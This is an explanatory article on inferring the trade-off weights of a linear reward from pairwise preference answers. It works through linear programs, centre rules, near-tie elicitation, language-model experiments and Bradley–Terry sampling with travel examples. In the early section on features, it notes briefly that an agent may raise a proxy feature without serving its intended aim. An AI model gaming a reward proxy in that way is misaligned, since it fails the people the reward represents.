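# Learning the trade-off weights of an additive reward from pairwise comparisons

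## How a comparison becomes a constraint on the weights

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning that uses evidence about people's preferences to infer what an artificial agent should aim for. Most of the work takes place in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to maximise a numerical score called the reward. The reward has to represent everything the designer cares about, and in most tasks some of those things conflict. A faster journey costs more, and a cheaper one is often less comfortable. Before an agent can plan journeys for somebody, someone has to determine how much money and how much discomfort a saved minute is worth to that person.

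One way to learn a person's trade-off weights is to show them two options at a time, ask which they prefer, and infer the weights from their answers. The first steps need only elementary algebra. Researchers disagree mainly about what to do with the result.

### Features, trajectories and the additive reward

The method starts with a set of features, which are measured quantities that each stand for one objective. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) describes how a designer might choose them for a car journey. The designer could first list aims such as avoiding traffic, avoiding tolls and driving smoothly. Asking why each of these matters leads to more basic aims, such as saving time, saving money and keeping the passenger comfortable. These can be represented by the trip's duration in seconds, its cost in dollars and a satisfaction score from the passenger.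 The satisfaction score is a proxy, because comfort can't be measured directly, and Shi and Knox warn that an agent may find ways to raise a proxy without serving the aim behind it.

A trajectory is one complete course of behaviour, for instance a journey from door to door. At each step t the agent is in some state s_t, and that state has feature values φ(s_t). An additive reward multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the products, which gives w·φ(s_t) for the step. Because the weights do not change from one step to the next, they can come outside the sum over the whole journey:

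w·φ(s₀) + w·φ(s₁) + w·φ(s₂) + … = w·(φ(s₀) + φ(s₁) + φ(s₂) + …)

The right-hand side depends only on the feature totals, so two journeys with the same totals earn the same reward, whatever happened along the way and in whatever order. Some authors discount later steps, which changes the totals but not the algebra. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, drop the list of steps and treat a trajectory as its vector of totals. This lets them ask about behaviour that no agent has ever carried out. In their pandemic example, they could ask for a comparison between a low number of critical cases under a long, strict lockdown and a higher number under looser rules.

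The ratio of two trade-off weights is an exchange rate between their features. If w₁ is the weight on minutes saved and w₂ the weight on dollars saved, then w₁/w₂ dollars make up for one lost minute. With w₁ = 0.4 and w₂ = 0.2, a minute is worth two dollars. A weight has no meaning by itself, since it depends on the unit of its feature and on the size of the other weights.

The usual defence of the additive form goes back to Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Inverse reinforcement learning recovers a reward from observed behaviour, assuming that the behaviour is optimal under that reward. One can look for a separate reward for every state only when there are few states, so for very large or infinite state spaces Ng and Russell used a weighted sum of features. As Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018), one then needs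 to find only one number per feature, which can be done with linear programming, a standard and fast optimisation method. Shi and Knox summarise the other arguments: linear rewards are generally sufficient, they let a designer relax a constraint in return for a penalty, and anything non-linear can go into the features. For example, if lateness only matters after nine o'clock, "minutes late after nine" can be a feature, and the reward is still a weighted sum.

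Shi and Knox add that linear rewards are easier to interpret, and they concede that their own geometric method would make no sense without them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues assume a linear reward because their method of choosing questions requires one. These arguments are mostly about what is practical to compute. Only the claim that a linear reward is sufficient concerns people's actual preferences, and it holds only under conditions on how one objective affects the value of another.

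### Why people compare instead of stating weights

Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain why asking people for the weights tends to fail, even when the weights are the only missing part of the reward. A driver on a motorway balances following distance, speed, distance from the kerb and from pedestrians, a slight preference for the middle lane and a reluctance to change lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could confidently write down the weights for driving well. They also report, from their own work with robots and from conversations with engineers, that designers often adjust the reward by hand until the behaviour looks right.

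Abbeel and Ng's remedy was to infer the reward from how an expert drives. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, points out that this method relies on near-optimal demonstrations, which people can rarely give to a robot. Remote control is awkward, a robot may have many joints to coordinate, and human attention is limited. A person who cannot steer a robot arm smoothly may still be able to tell which of two motions is smoother.

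According to *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), asking people to choose between two options keeps both the interface and the mental effort as simple as possible. But each choice carries at most one bit of information, because it reveals only which option the respondent prefers, not by how much. Wilde and colleagues propose a slider on which the respondent also marks the strength of the preference. Results from their simulations and two user studies with a real robot suggest that the slider improves learning. However, it requires a finer judgement than a plain choice does, and it adds another unknown, which is how large a difference in reward a particular person would mark as a strong preference.

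The algebra is the same whether a person or a language model answers the questions. In some of their experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues have a language model answer them from a written description of the task's objectives.

### From an answer to a half-space

Suppose a respondent prefers option A to option B, and suppose for now that the respondent judges by an additive reward and makes no mistakes. Then the reward of A is at least as high as that of B:

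w·φ(A) ≥ w·φ(B)

Moving everything to one side gives

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ 0, or w·Δ ≥ 0,

where Δ, the difference vector, holds the features of the preferred option minus those of the other. Whoever wrote the question knows Δ. The unknown is w, and the inequality divides all possible weight vectors into those that agree with the answer and those that do not. The border between them, where w·Δ = 0, is a flat surface through the origin at right angles to Δ. The weights that agree with the answer fill one side of it, a half-space, and hence the inequality has the name half-space constraint.

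Whatever the two options have in common cancels in the subtraction, so choosing between a 30-minute trip for $20 and a 40-minute trip for $15 amounts to choosing between saving 10 minutes and saving $5. This is convenient, but it is a strong assumption. It implies that the respondent would make the same choice if the trips lasted five hours or the fares ran into the hundreds of dollars, as long as the differences stayed the same.

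A second answer adds a second half-space, and the true weights must lie in both. The set of weights that satisfy every answer so far is the feasible region. It is always convex, meaning that any weighted average of two weight vectors in the region is also in the region. This holds because if w·Δ and v·Δ are both at least zero, so is the product of Δ with any weighted average of w and v. Because the region has flat sides and no holes or dents, searching it takes little compute.

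### Fixing the scale

Multiplying every weight by the same positive number doesn't change the sign of w·Δ. The weights (2, 1, 2) and (0.4, 0.2, 0.4) therefore imply the same preference in every comparison, and no amount of data can distinguish them. Only the ratios matter, so we can pick one representative for each set of ratios without losing anything. Shi and Knox at first take the vector of length one. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, instead require non-negative weights that sum to 1. The travel example below follows this second convention, which lets us read each weight as a share of the total.

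Ruling out negative weights is a stronger restriction than fixing a scale, because it assumes that everyone wants more of every feature or is indifferent to it. A designer can often make this true by choosing the direction of measurement, which is why the example counts minutes saved rather than minutes spent. This would not work for a feature such as a talkative driver, which some passengers enjoy and others dislike, so the range for its weight must include negative values.

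Normalising the weights to sum to 1 also removes the useless solution in which every weight is zero. With that solution, w·Δ is zero for every pair, so the inequality w·Δ ≥ 0 holds whatever the respondent answers. An upper limit on the size of the weights, such as Abbeel and Ng place on theirs, would still allow them all to be zero. Inverse reinforcement learning has had the same problem from the beginning, since an agent with a reward of zero everywhere has no reason to choose one action over another. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* already treats the large number of rewards that fit the same behaviour as a key issue, and *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives the algebraic reason for the worst case: the zero vector always solves the system of equations that the observed behaviour produces.

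### The travel example

A traveller is choosing between ways of crossing a city. The features are minutes saved, dollars saved and comfort points, with weights w₁, w₂ and w₃. The possible normalised weights form a triangle. At each corner, the traveller cares about only one thing: time at (1, 0, 0), money at (0, 1, 0) and comfort at (0, 0, 1). Every point in the triangle is possible before the traveller answers the first of three questions.

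| The traveller prefers | Difference vector Δ | Constraint | Exchange rate it implies | Share of the triangle left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes to 5 dollars | (10, −5, 0) | 10w₁ ≥ 5w₂ | a minute is worth at least $0.50 | 67% |
| 6 dollars to 3 comfort points | (0, 6, −3) | 6w₂ ≥ 3w₃ | a comfort point is worth at most $2 | 38% |
| 4 comfort points to 4 minutes | (−4, 0, 4) | 4w₃ ≥ 4w₁ | a comfort point is worth at least a minute | 6.4% |

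The first answer removes the third of the triangle where money weighs more than twice as much as time. The boundary is a line from the comfort corner to the point (1/3, 2/3, 0) on the opposite side. The second answer cuts the remaining region along a line from the time corner, leaving a smaller triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/3, 2/3, 0) and (1/7, 2/7, 4/7).

At one of those corners, (1, 0, 0), the traveller cares about neither dollars nor comfort, so both options in the second question have zero value and the constraint holds only as 0 ≥ 0. Normalisation excludes total indifference, but weights that make the traveller indifferent between the options in a particular question can still satisfy the constraints. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) treats a broader version of this problem, in which the feasible set includes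 degenerate rewards and anyone who needs a single reward must find a way to avoid picking one of them.

In the example, the third answer happens to remove that corner. The remaining triangle has corners (1/7, 2/7, 4/7), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (2/5, 1/5, 2/5) and covers 9/140 of the original.

The answers also imply limits that the traveller never stated. A minute is worth no more than a comfort point, and a comfort point is worth no more than $2, so a minute is worth between $0.50 and $2, even though no question put an upper limit on its dollar value. Similar reasoning shows that a comfort point is worth between $0.50 and $2, and between one and four minutes. The answers have ruled out nearly 94% of the triangle, but each of these exchange rates is still uncertain by a factor of four.

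The percentages also depend on the units, because they are shares of area. If the example had counted money in cents, the first answer alone would have left about 2% of the triangle instead of 67%, even though the traveller would have revealed the same thing, that a minute is worth at least 50 cents. The percentages are useful for following how a region shrinks in one fixed set of units, but they do not measure knowledge in any absolute sense.

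### Three ways to use the answers

The traveller's answers so far don't determine whether they would rather save 5 minutes or 5 dollars. Saving 5 minutes is worth twice as much as saving 5 dollars at the corner (2/5, 1/5, 2/5), but half as much at (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), and both corners agree with every answer. An agent acting for the traveller must still choose between the two.

A learning method can treat the answers as exact constraints and use a linear program to find a set of weights that satisfies them all, which it then adopts. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose this for answers from a language model. They conjecture, but do not show, that the standard assumptions about human error may not suit such a respondent.

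A learner can treat the answers as noisy evidence. Wilde and colleagues give good reasons to expect noise: a respondent may consider features that the designer left out, may not think in weighted sums, or may be unsure. An answer then makes some weights less probable without ruling them out. In the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that the respondent picks A over B is a logistic function of the difference in their rewards. The result is a probability distribution over the weights. The learner can represent it with a set of samples and use their average as the estimate.

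The agent can also keep the whole region and check whether all the remaining weights favour the same option. For 5 minutes against 5 dollars, w·Δ ranges from −1.25 to 1 over the region, so some remaining weights favour each option and the answers so far do not decide between them. For 10 minutes against 4 dollars, it ranges from about 0.29 to 3.2, so every remaining weight vector favours the minutes, and the agent can choose them without having asked about that pair. This third position uses the bounds to make the decision. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also compute them, but use them to select the next question and still finish with a single estimate.

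The algebra doesn't determine which of the three is reasonable. A question that splits the region in half is the most informative one for a respondent who never errs, but a real person may be close to indifferent between its options and likely to answer carelessly. If two answers contradict each other, the exact method is left with an empty region, while the noisy method treats the contradiction as an ordinary mistake. Two travellers who value their time differently may also contradict each other without either making a mistake. So may a single careful traveller whose value for a minute changes with the length of the trip, in which case no fixed set of weights will fit.

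## Treating answers as exact: the linear program and the point it returns

The first position takes the respondent at their word, and the learner discards for good any weights that contradict an answer.

### The case for exact answers

The main advantage of treating answers as exact is that the designer has to assume little about the respondent. A model of human error needs a formula for how often people choose the worse option, and usually a number for how careless the respondent is. The designer can't observe either directly, and a bad guess distorts the estimated weights. Exact constraints need neither. The result is also easy to check, by taking the dot product of the weights with each difference vector and seeing whether it is positive. Weights fitted with an error model may contradict some of the answers, and the designer then has to tell the respondent that those answers were treated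 as mistakes.

Shi and Knox make the stronger claim that, under this approach, answers can never contradict one another, so the designer needs no rule for settling conflicts. They construct each question so that the border between the two possible answers runs through the inside of the feasible region, and part of the region therefore survives whichever option the respondent picks. They add that their method produces definite weights, whereas sampling-based methods produce probabilistic ones.

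However, consistent answers can still be wrong. Suppose the traveller's true weights are (0.3, 0.3, 0.4), but a slip reverses the third answer in the travel example, so that 4 minutes appear to be worth more than 4 comfort points. The constraint w₁ ≥ w₃ then replaces w₃ ≥ w₁. The new feasible region covers about 32% of the triangle and excludes the true weights. Further questions of Shi and Knox's kind would keep narrowing this region without ever producing a contradiction that reveals the slip.

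The assumption therefore suits a simulation that calculates its answers from a known reward better than it suits a person, who will make slips over hundreds of questions. A language model that works from a written description may fall somewhere in between, especially if the learner asks it each question more than once. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked their model about every pair three times and kept the majority answer. This removes some of the random variation, but it can't correct a misreading that the model repeats every time.

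### The feasibility linear program

A linear program looks for values that satisfy a list of linear equations and inequalities, usually while maximising or minimising some linear function of them. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues use a feasibility program, which has nothing to maximise and only asks for some w that meets every requirement. Each pair of options A and B contributes one line:

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≥ ε if the respondent preferred A

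w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) ≤ −ε if the respondent preferred B

w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) = 0 if the respondent was indifferent

A final requirement, ‖w‖ ≤ C, limits the size of the weights.

The tolerance ε is a small positive number, set to 0.0001 in the experiments. Linear programs can't handle a strict inequality such as w·Δ > 0, so this one requires the preferred option's reward to be at least ε higher. A single clear preference then excludes the all-zero solution. The second line is printed with ε on the right instead of −ε, which looks like a misprint because it would admit weights that slightly favour the option the respondent rejected.

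The tolerance works only in combination with the size limit. Without a limit, scaling up w could push any positive margin above ε, and the tolerance would exclude only indifference. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' implementation keeps each weight between −1 and 1, which allows negative weights, then rescales the solution so that the absolute values of the weights add up to 1.

The equality for ties restricts the weights much more than the two inequalities do. If the traveller called 10 minutes and 8 dollars equal, the program would set the value of a minute at exactly $0.80, and the feasible region would shrink from a triangle to a line segment. One more tie, say between comfort points and minutes, would fix all three weights. People who say two options are about the same to them rarely mean anything so precise.

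### Choosing one point from the region

Usually many weight vectors meet all the requirements. The program returns one of them, but its formulation doesn't determine which. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the solution need not be unique. In practice, the choice depends on the solver. Simplex solvers, which are among the most common, move between corners of the feasible region and stop at one that meets the requirements. In the travel example, with weights that sum to 1, such a solver returns a point at or very near one of the triangle's three corners. A minute is worth $0.50 at two of those corners and $2 at the third.

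Each corner is also an odd interpretation of the traveller's answers, because it implies that they are indifferent (or within ε of indifferent) between the options in two of the three questions, although they expressed a clear preference in all three. A point well inside the region would be a more natural choice, but there are several ways to define one.

One is to give the program something to maximise. The largest-margin linear program looks for the weights that satisfy the least comfortably satisfied answer by as much as possible:

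maximise t, subject to w·Δ ≥ t for every answer, w₁ + w₂ + w₃ = 1 and no negative weights.

In lowest terms, the travel example's difference vectors are (2, −1, 0), (0, 2, −1) and (−1, 0, 1). At the best solution all three margins are equal, so 2w₁ − w₂ = 2w₂ − w₃ = w₃ − w₁ = t. Since the weights sum to 1, t = 3/16 and the weights are (0.250, 0.313, 0.438). If we instead use the differences as the traveller saw them, (10, −5, 0), (0, 6, −3) and (−4, 0, 4), the weights become (0.241, 0.335, 0.424).

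Both versions describe the same half-spaces. Preferring 10 minutes to 5 dollars gives an additive learner the same information as preferring 2 minutes to 1 dollar. But the larger numbers produce a larger margin at the same distance from the border, so the program's estimate can lie closer to that border. This might be justified if people were more reliable when more was at stake, but not when the learner treats every answer as exact.

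The Chebyshev centre avoids this problem. It is the centre of the largest ball that fits inside the region (a circle if the region is a triangle). A linear program can find it by dividing each margin by the length of its difference vector, measured within the plane where the weights sum to 1. This turns the margins into distances, so multiplying a difference vector by 10 has no effect. In a long, thin region, the largest ball may fit at many places along the length, in which case the centre is not unique.

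Shi and Knox use the analytic centre, mainly to position their next question, though the same point can serve as an estimate. It minimises the barrier function

−log(w·Δ₁) − log(w·Δ₂) − log(w·Δ₃) − …

with one term per constraint. Each term grows without limit as w approaches the border of its half-space, which keeps the solution away from all of them. Rescaling an answer only adds a constant to its term and doesn't move the minimum. They also describe the volumetric centre, the point where an ellipsoid built from the same distances to the borders has the largest volume. They expect the analytic centre to be sufficient when there are few features, and prefer the volumetric centre when answers are expensive, because it removes more of the region per question.

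The centroid is the average of all points in the region. In a triangle, it is the average of the three corners. With many features, calculating it exactly becomes impractical, so the usual solution is to average many points sampled from the region.

| Rule, applied to the same three answers | Weights on time, money and comfort | Implied value of a minute |
|---|---|---|
| Corner of the region | any of the three corners | $0.50 or $2.00 |
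| Largest margin, answers in lowest terms | (0.250, 0.313, 0.438) | $0.80 |
| Largest margin, answers as asked | (0.241, 0.335, 0.424) | $0.72 |
| Chebyshev centre | (0.269, 0.317, 0.414) | $0.85 |
| Analytic centre of the three answers | (0.264, 0.329, 0.407) | $0.80 |
| Centroid | (0.264, 0.329, 0.407) | $0.80 |

The last two rules agree here only because the region is a triangle and each answer supplies one of its sides. The analytic centre depends on the list of constraints as well as on the region they enclose. If the traveller answered the first question twice, the region would stay the same, but the analytic centre would move to (0.298, 0.296, 0.405) and the value of a minute would rise to $1.01. The original centre would also shift slightly, to (0.268, 0.329, 0.403), if we counted the requirements that no weight be negative, even though the three answers already imply them.

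Repeated and redundant answers don't affect the centroid, but it depends on the units of the features. If we measure money in cents and again make the weights sum to 1, the triangle changes shape, and a minute is worth about $0.73 at its centroid. An agent that used the centroid to choose between saving 10 minutes and saving $7.50 would therefore save the time if the designer had recorded money in dollars, but the money if the designer had recorded it in cents.

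All of these points satisfy every answer, so choosing among them requires a further criterion, and each rule adds its own. The centroid, for instance, is the natural choice if all the weights in the region are equally probable, but the exact approach was supposed to avoid assumptions about probability. There is good reason to prefer a central point to a corner, since it limits how far the estimate can be from the true weights. It is harder to justify preferring one centre to another, and if that choice affects what an agent does, the agent's behaviour depends partly on the designer's convention.

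### Recovering the weights from near-ties

Because a tie fixes an exchange rate and a preference only limits it, a learner could look for ties. *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) takes this approach. The respondent compares policies instead of single trajectories, where a policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state. Chance events can make the same policy turn out differently each time, so its value V is a vector of expected feature totals, and its reward to the respondent is w·V. The agent already has a complete model of its environment, including the probability of every outcome, so it can calculate V for any policy without asking anyone.

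The respondent in this model makes no random errors but cannot detect very small differences. If the rewards of two policies differ by more than a threshold θ, the respondent names the better one. Otherwise they call the two indistinguishable. Doubling every weight doubles the gaps in reward between policies, so a respondent with larger weights can tell more policies apart. Shao and colleagues therefore do not normalise the weights.

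The algorithm first chooses a benchmark policy, π₁. For each of the k objectives, it computes the policy that does best on that objective alone, and the respondent compares these k policies to pick the benchmark. The benchmark's reward has to be reasonably large because the algorithm will measure everything else against it. Shao and colleagues show that it is at least 1/(2k) of the best possible policy's reward. Each of the k policies gets at least as much reward from its own objective as the best policy does, and no weight or feature is negative, so their rewards add up to at least the best policy's reward. At least one of them must therefore have at least 1/k of that reward. The respondent's limited ability to tell policies apart can lower this by up to θ, which Shao and colleagues assume is no more than half of that amount.

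The algorithm then adds policies until their value vectors span every direction in which policies can differ. At each step it picks the policy whose value vector reaches furthest along a direction orthogonal to all the value vectors it already has. This produces d policies in total, where d is at most k, and requires no questions. The algorithm doesn't simply use the k specialists because some of their value vectors may be combinations of the others and so add no information about the weights. Only the benchmark depends on the respondent, and there are at most k possible benchmarks, so the designer can reuse these calculations for any number of people.

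The next questions measure the value of each of these policies relative to the benchmark, π₁. A direct comparison would show only which is better, so Shao and colleagues assume that the agent can also do nothing, which has a value of zero on every objective. A policy that follows π₁ with probability a, and otherwise does nothing, is worth exactly a times as much as π₁. The algorithm raises or lowers a after each answer, and can thus find the value at which the respondent sees no difference between this mixture and the other policy. If the other policy is worth more than π₁, the algorithm mixes that policy with doing nothing instead. Shao and colleagues compare this to choosing coffee beans, where the designer could dilute one cup with water until the drinker likes it no better than another.

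Suppose the traveller with weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) has access to three policies, which save 10 minutes, save 5 dollars and add 6 comfort points. They are worth 3, 1.5 and 2.4, so the first is the benchmark. The traveller would consider a 50% chance of saving 10 minutes equal to saving 5 dollars, and an 80% chance equal to the 6 comfort points. The algorithm sets the reward of the benchmark to 1 and solves:

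10w₁ = 1

0.5 × 10w₁ − 5w₂ = 0

0.8 × 10w₁ − 6w₃ = 0

The solution is w₁ = 0.1, w₂ = 0.1 and w₃ ≈ 0.133, which normalises to (0.3, 0.3, 0.4). Shao and colleagues call this step a linear program, but it is a system of linear equations. Once the ratios are known, no region remains from which to choose a centre, except in directions that make no difference to any available policy.

In practice the ratios are only approximate. Shao and colleagues prove that each is within 4k²θ/v* of its true value, where v* is the reward of the best policy. Small errors in the ratios can cause large errors in the weights. If a second policy differs from the benchmark only in some other feature, and by too little for the respondent to notice, the algorithm may set their ratio to 1 and give that feature a weight of zero. The algorithm therefore searches for policies that reach as far as possible in each new direction.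 If even the furthest-reaching policy hardly differs from the rest, the weight in that direction may be badly wrong, but the error has little effect on behaviour because no policy can change that feature much.

The guarantee therefore applies to the chosen policy and not to the weights. With a number of comparisons on the order of k log(k/θ), the reward that the respondent loses by following the estimated weights is at most on the order of

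(√k + 1)^(d + 14/3) × θ^(1/3).

The number of questions is modest, since making the threshold a thousand times smaller adds only a fixed number of questions per objective. But the same change reduces the bound on the loss only by a factor of 10, and the bound grows exponentially with d. The proof in the appendix in fact gives an exponent of d + 16/3. A second version of the algorithm ignores directions in which no policy reaches beyond a certain distance, which reduces the bound to the order of k^(13/6) × θ^(1/3). With three objectives that can vary independently, the factor in front of θ^(1/3) drops from about 2,200 to about 11, leaving aside constants that neither bound specifies. The cut-off distance depends on θ, which the designer doesn't know, but Shao and colleagues suggest estimating it by comparing the benchmark with slightly diluted copies of itself. They leave open whether the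 cube root can be improved.

The method also assumes that the respondent judges gambles by their averages. Shao and colleagues compare a drive to the airport that takes 40 minutes on 90% of days and 3 hours on the rest with a subway ride that always takes an hour. The drive takes 54 minutes on average, so a respondent who cares only about travel time should prefer it, but many people with a flight to catch would take the subway. A respondent who dislikes uncertainty would undervalue every diluted policy, and the algorithm would wrongly treat that dislike as information about the weights.

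Policies are also hard to show to people. A list of states and actions means little to most people, and a random sample of trajectories may leave out rare events such as crashes. Shao and colleagues prove that a set of at most k + 1 trajectories, each with a probability, can exactly match a policy's expected feature totals, and they give an efficient way to compute such a set. With three objectives, the traveller might have to weigh up to four possible journeys on each side of a comparison.

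### Tests on pandemic rules, insulin and traffic

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested the feasibility program as part of a larger method called EARS, in which a language model first proposes the features and their plausible ranges. The learner then constructs synthetic trajectories by drawing feature totals from those ranges, so no agent acts in the environment. It collects comparisons between pairs of these trajectories that differ in at most two features.

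They used simulators for three tasks: setting lockdown rules during a pandemic, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and controlling a fleet of autonomous vehicles on a highway. Each task had two true rewards, both taken from earlier work. In the pandemic task, for example, both rewards treat an extra 0.2% of the population in critical condition as equal to changing the rules by one stage. One also penalises tighter rules when few people are infected.

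Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues measured success with the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). The coefficient compares the orders in which two rewards rank a set of trajectories. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

In the most practical test, a language model answered the comparisons. Another model had written it a detailed description of each true reward, including the exchange rates. As a baseline, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model the same description and asked it to write the reward function directly.

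| True reward | Reward function written directly | Weights learned from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic, with a penalty for needless tightening | near 0 | 0.32 |
| Pandemic, without that penalty | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Insulin, mainly health risk | 0.21 | 0.84 |
| Insulin, mainly cost of treatment | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Traffic, speed and safe distances | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Traffic, speed only | 1.00 | 0.97 |

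These are averages over three runs, with standard errors of up to 0.20. The clearest improvement is on the first insulin reward, where the correlation still rises from 0.27 to 0.85 with a vaguer description of the kind a person might realistically write. Comparisons help little with the first traffic reward. With the detailed description, the result is no better than chance given its standard error, and with the vaguer one, the correlation falls from 0.27 to about zero.

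In the first pandemic task, the model that wrote the reward directly was given the correct exchange rates, but its ranking was almost unrelated to the true one. Having the right rates was evidently not enough to build a working reward. Comparisons raised the correlation to 0.32, which would still be a weak basis for public health policy.

A separate test replaced the language model with a simulated respondent that followed the true reward. In one version, the respondent answered 1,000 comparisons without error, and the linear program found the weights. In another, it answered 2,000 comparisons with random errors, and a logistic model was used instead. Both versions reached a correlation of 0.90 on the speed-only traffic reward. With the noisy answers, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.94 for the two pandemic rewards and 0.74 and 0.71 for the two insulin rewards. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues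 report that learning from comparisons did much better than direct prompting where prompting did badly, and slightly worse where prompting did well.

This test somewhat favoured the method. The true rewards apply only to real simulator steps, so they could not be used to compare made-up trajectories. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead fitted a substitute reward to the true ranking of their evaluation trajectories and had the simulated respondent answer according to it. The answers therefore contained information about the trajectories later used to score the learned weights.

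Much of the success also comes from the features. When Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues skipped the design step and used the simulator's raw measurements as features, the correlation in the version with noisy answers fell from 0.94 to around zero on the second pandemic reward, and from 0.71 to 0.07 on the second insulin reward. They also compared their approach with two methods that learn from real trajectories. Learning the weights from made-up trajectories took far fewer answers than one of these methods and matched or beat the other. But both of those methods fitted neural networks to the raw measurements, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the advantage came from the weight fitting rather than the features.

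Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues used whichever solution their solver returned. The choice may matter little after 1,000 answers about a handful of features, because the feasible region is likely to be small by then. But 1,000 comparisons would take a person more than four hours at 15 seconds each, and someone who stopped after ten or twenty would leave a much larger region. They also didn't train an agent on the learned rewards, which Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues considered too resource-intensive. A rank correlation measures agreement across the whole ordering, whereas a trained agent seeks out the top-ranked trajectories, where a few errors could do the most damage.

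No people answered comparisons in any of these experiments. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose a study with experts in each field. They consider it an open question whether people can meaningfully compare made-up trajectories, some of which might be physically impossible.

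## Treating answers as noisy evidence: sampled hypotheses and the average weight

The second position is that respondents will make mistakes, especially when two options are worth nearly the same to them. Each answer therefore shifts the learner's belief about the weights instead of ruling some of them out.

### The case for shifting belief

The traveller with true weights of (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) slipped on the third question, which made an exact learner permanently discard those weights. To this traveller, the 4 comfort points in that question are worth 1.6 and the 4 minutes 1.2, while the options in the first question were worth 3 and 1.5. A slip is more likely on the third question because its options are closer in value, yet exact constraints treat both answers as equally reliable.

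A learner that allows for mistaken answers is less affected by one, because later answers can outweigh it. Mistakes on close calls also tend to matter less, because the chosen option is only slightly worse than the other.

The samples also show how uncertain the learned weights are, which a single weight vector from a linear program would not. In Bıyık's driving experiments, two participants had unusual preferences. One preferred hitting another car to leaving the road, and the other regarded some collisions as near-misses that were acceptable for the sake of speed. Their learned preferences were more uncertain than those of the other participants.

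### The Bradley–Terry model and Bayes' rule

To shift belief by the right amount, the learner needs the probability of each answer under each possible set of weights. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. If Δ holds the features of A minus those of B, the model gives

P(A preferred to B, given w) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β w·Δ)).

The rationality coefficient β describes how consistently the respondent picks the better option. At β = 0, every answer is a coin toss. At β = 1, the respondent picks the better option 73% of the time if its reward is higher by 1, and 95% of the time if it is higher by 3. If the rewards are equal, the respondent picks each option 50% of the time for any β.

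With β = 1, the traveller would get the three questions wrong with probabilities of 18%, 35% and 40%. The chance of three correct answers is only 32%, so an exact learner would exclude the true weights about two times in three. A traveller with β = 1 is rather careless, but even at β = 5 the chance of at least one mistake is 16%.

Bayes' rule then combines the answers:

probability of w after the answers ∝ prior probability of w × P(answer 1, given w) × P(answer 2, given w) × …

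The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side still has to be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. The prior is the belief about the weights before any comparisons. It can treat all weights as equally likely or draw on other evidence. Bıyık, for instance, gets a rough idea of the reward from a few demonstrations, then refines it with comparisons.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that each answer depends only on the weights and the current question. A traveller who repeats an earlier answer just to be consistent violates this assumption.

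Suppose the learner considers three hypotheses about the traveller's weights, all equally probable at first, and sets β = 1.

| Belief | (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any answer | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| After choosing 10 minutes over 5 dollars | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| After choosing 6 dollars over 3 comfort points | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.09 |
| After choosing 4 comfort points over 4 minutes | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.14 |

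An exact learner would keep only the first hypothesis, (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), because (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) contradicts the third answer and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3) contradicts the first. The noisy learner also favours the first hypothesis, but not by much. The three answers have probabilities of 0.97, 0.77 and 0.23 under (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), which multiply to 0.17. The product under (0.25, 0.3, 0.45) is 0.31, less than twice as large.

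### Drawing and reweighting samples

Three hypotheses are enough to show the arithmetic, but the possible weights form a continuum. Rescaling the probabilities over all of them requires an integral that becomes impractical to calculate when there are many features, but sampling the weights avoids it.

The Metropolis algorithm produces samples by taking small random steps through the possible weights. It proposes a step and compares the product of prior and likelihood at the new weights with the product at the current ones. If the new product is higher, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the current one. Between the hypotheses in the table, it would always accept a move from (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) to (0.25, 0.3, 0.45), and would accept the reverse move about 55% of the time, since 0.17/0.31 ≈ 0.55. The integral cancels because it would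 divide both products. The learner discards an initial stretch of visited positions and uses the rest as samples from the belief.

A learner can also keep a fixed set of samples, called particles, and give each a share of the probability. After every answer, it multiplies each share by the likelihood of that answer and rescales the total to 1, as in the table. This is fast, but after many answers a few particles hold nearly all the probability. The usual remedy is to draw a new set, in which probable particles appear several times, and then move each copy slightly, for example with a Metropolis step. Without these moves, the learner can only choose among the original samples, even if all of them are poor.

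Sampling is easier when the belief has a single peak. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) use a log-concave distribution. The logarithm of such a distribution is concave, which rules out two separate peaks. For an additive reward, the Bradley–Terry likelihood is log-concave in the weights, and so is the product of several such likelihoods.

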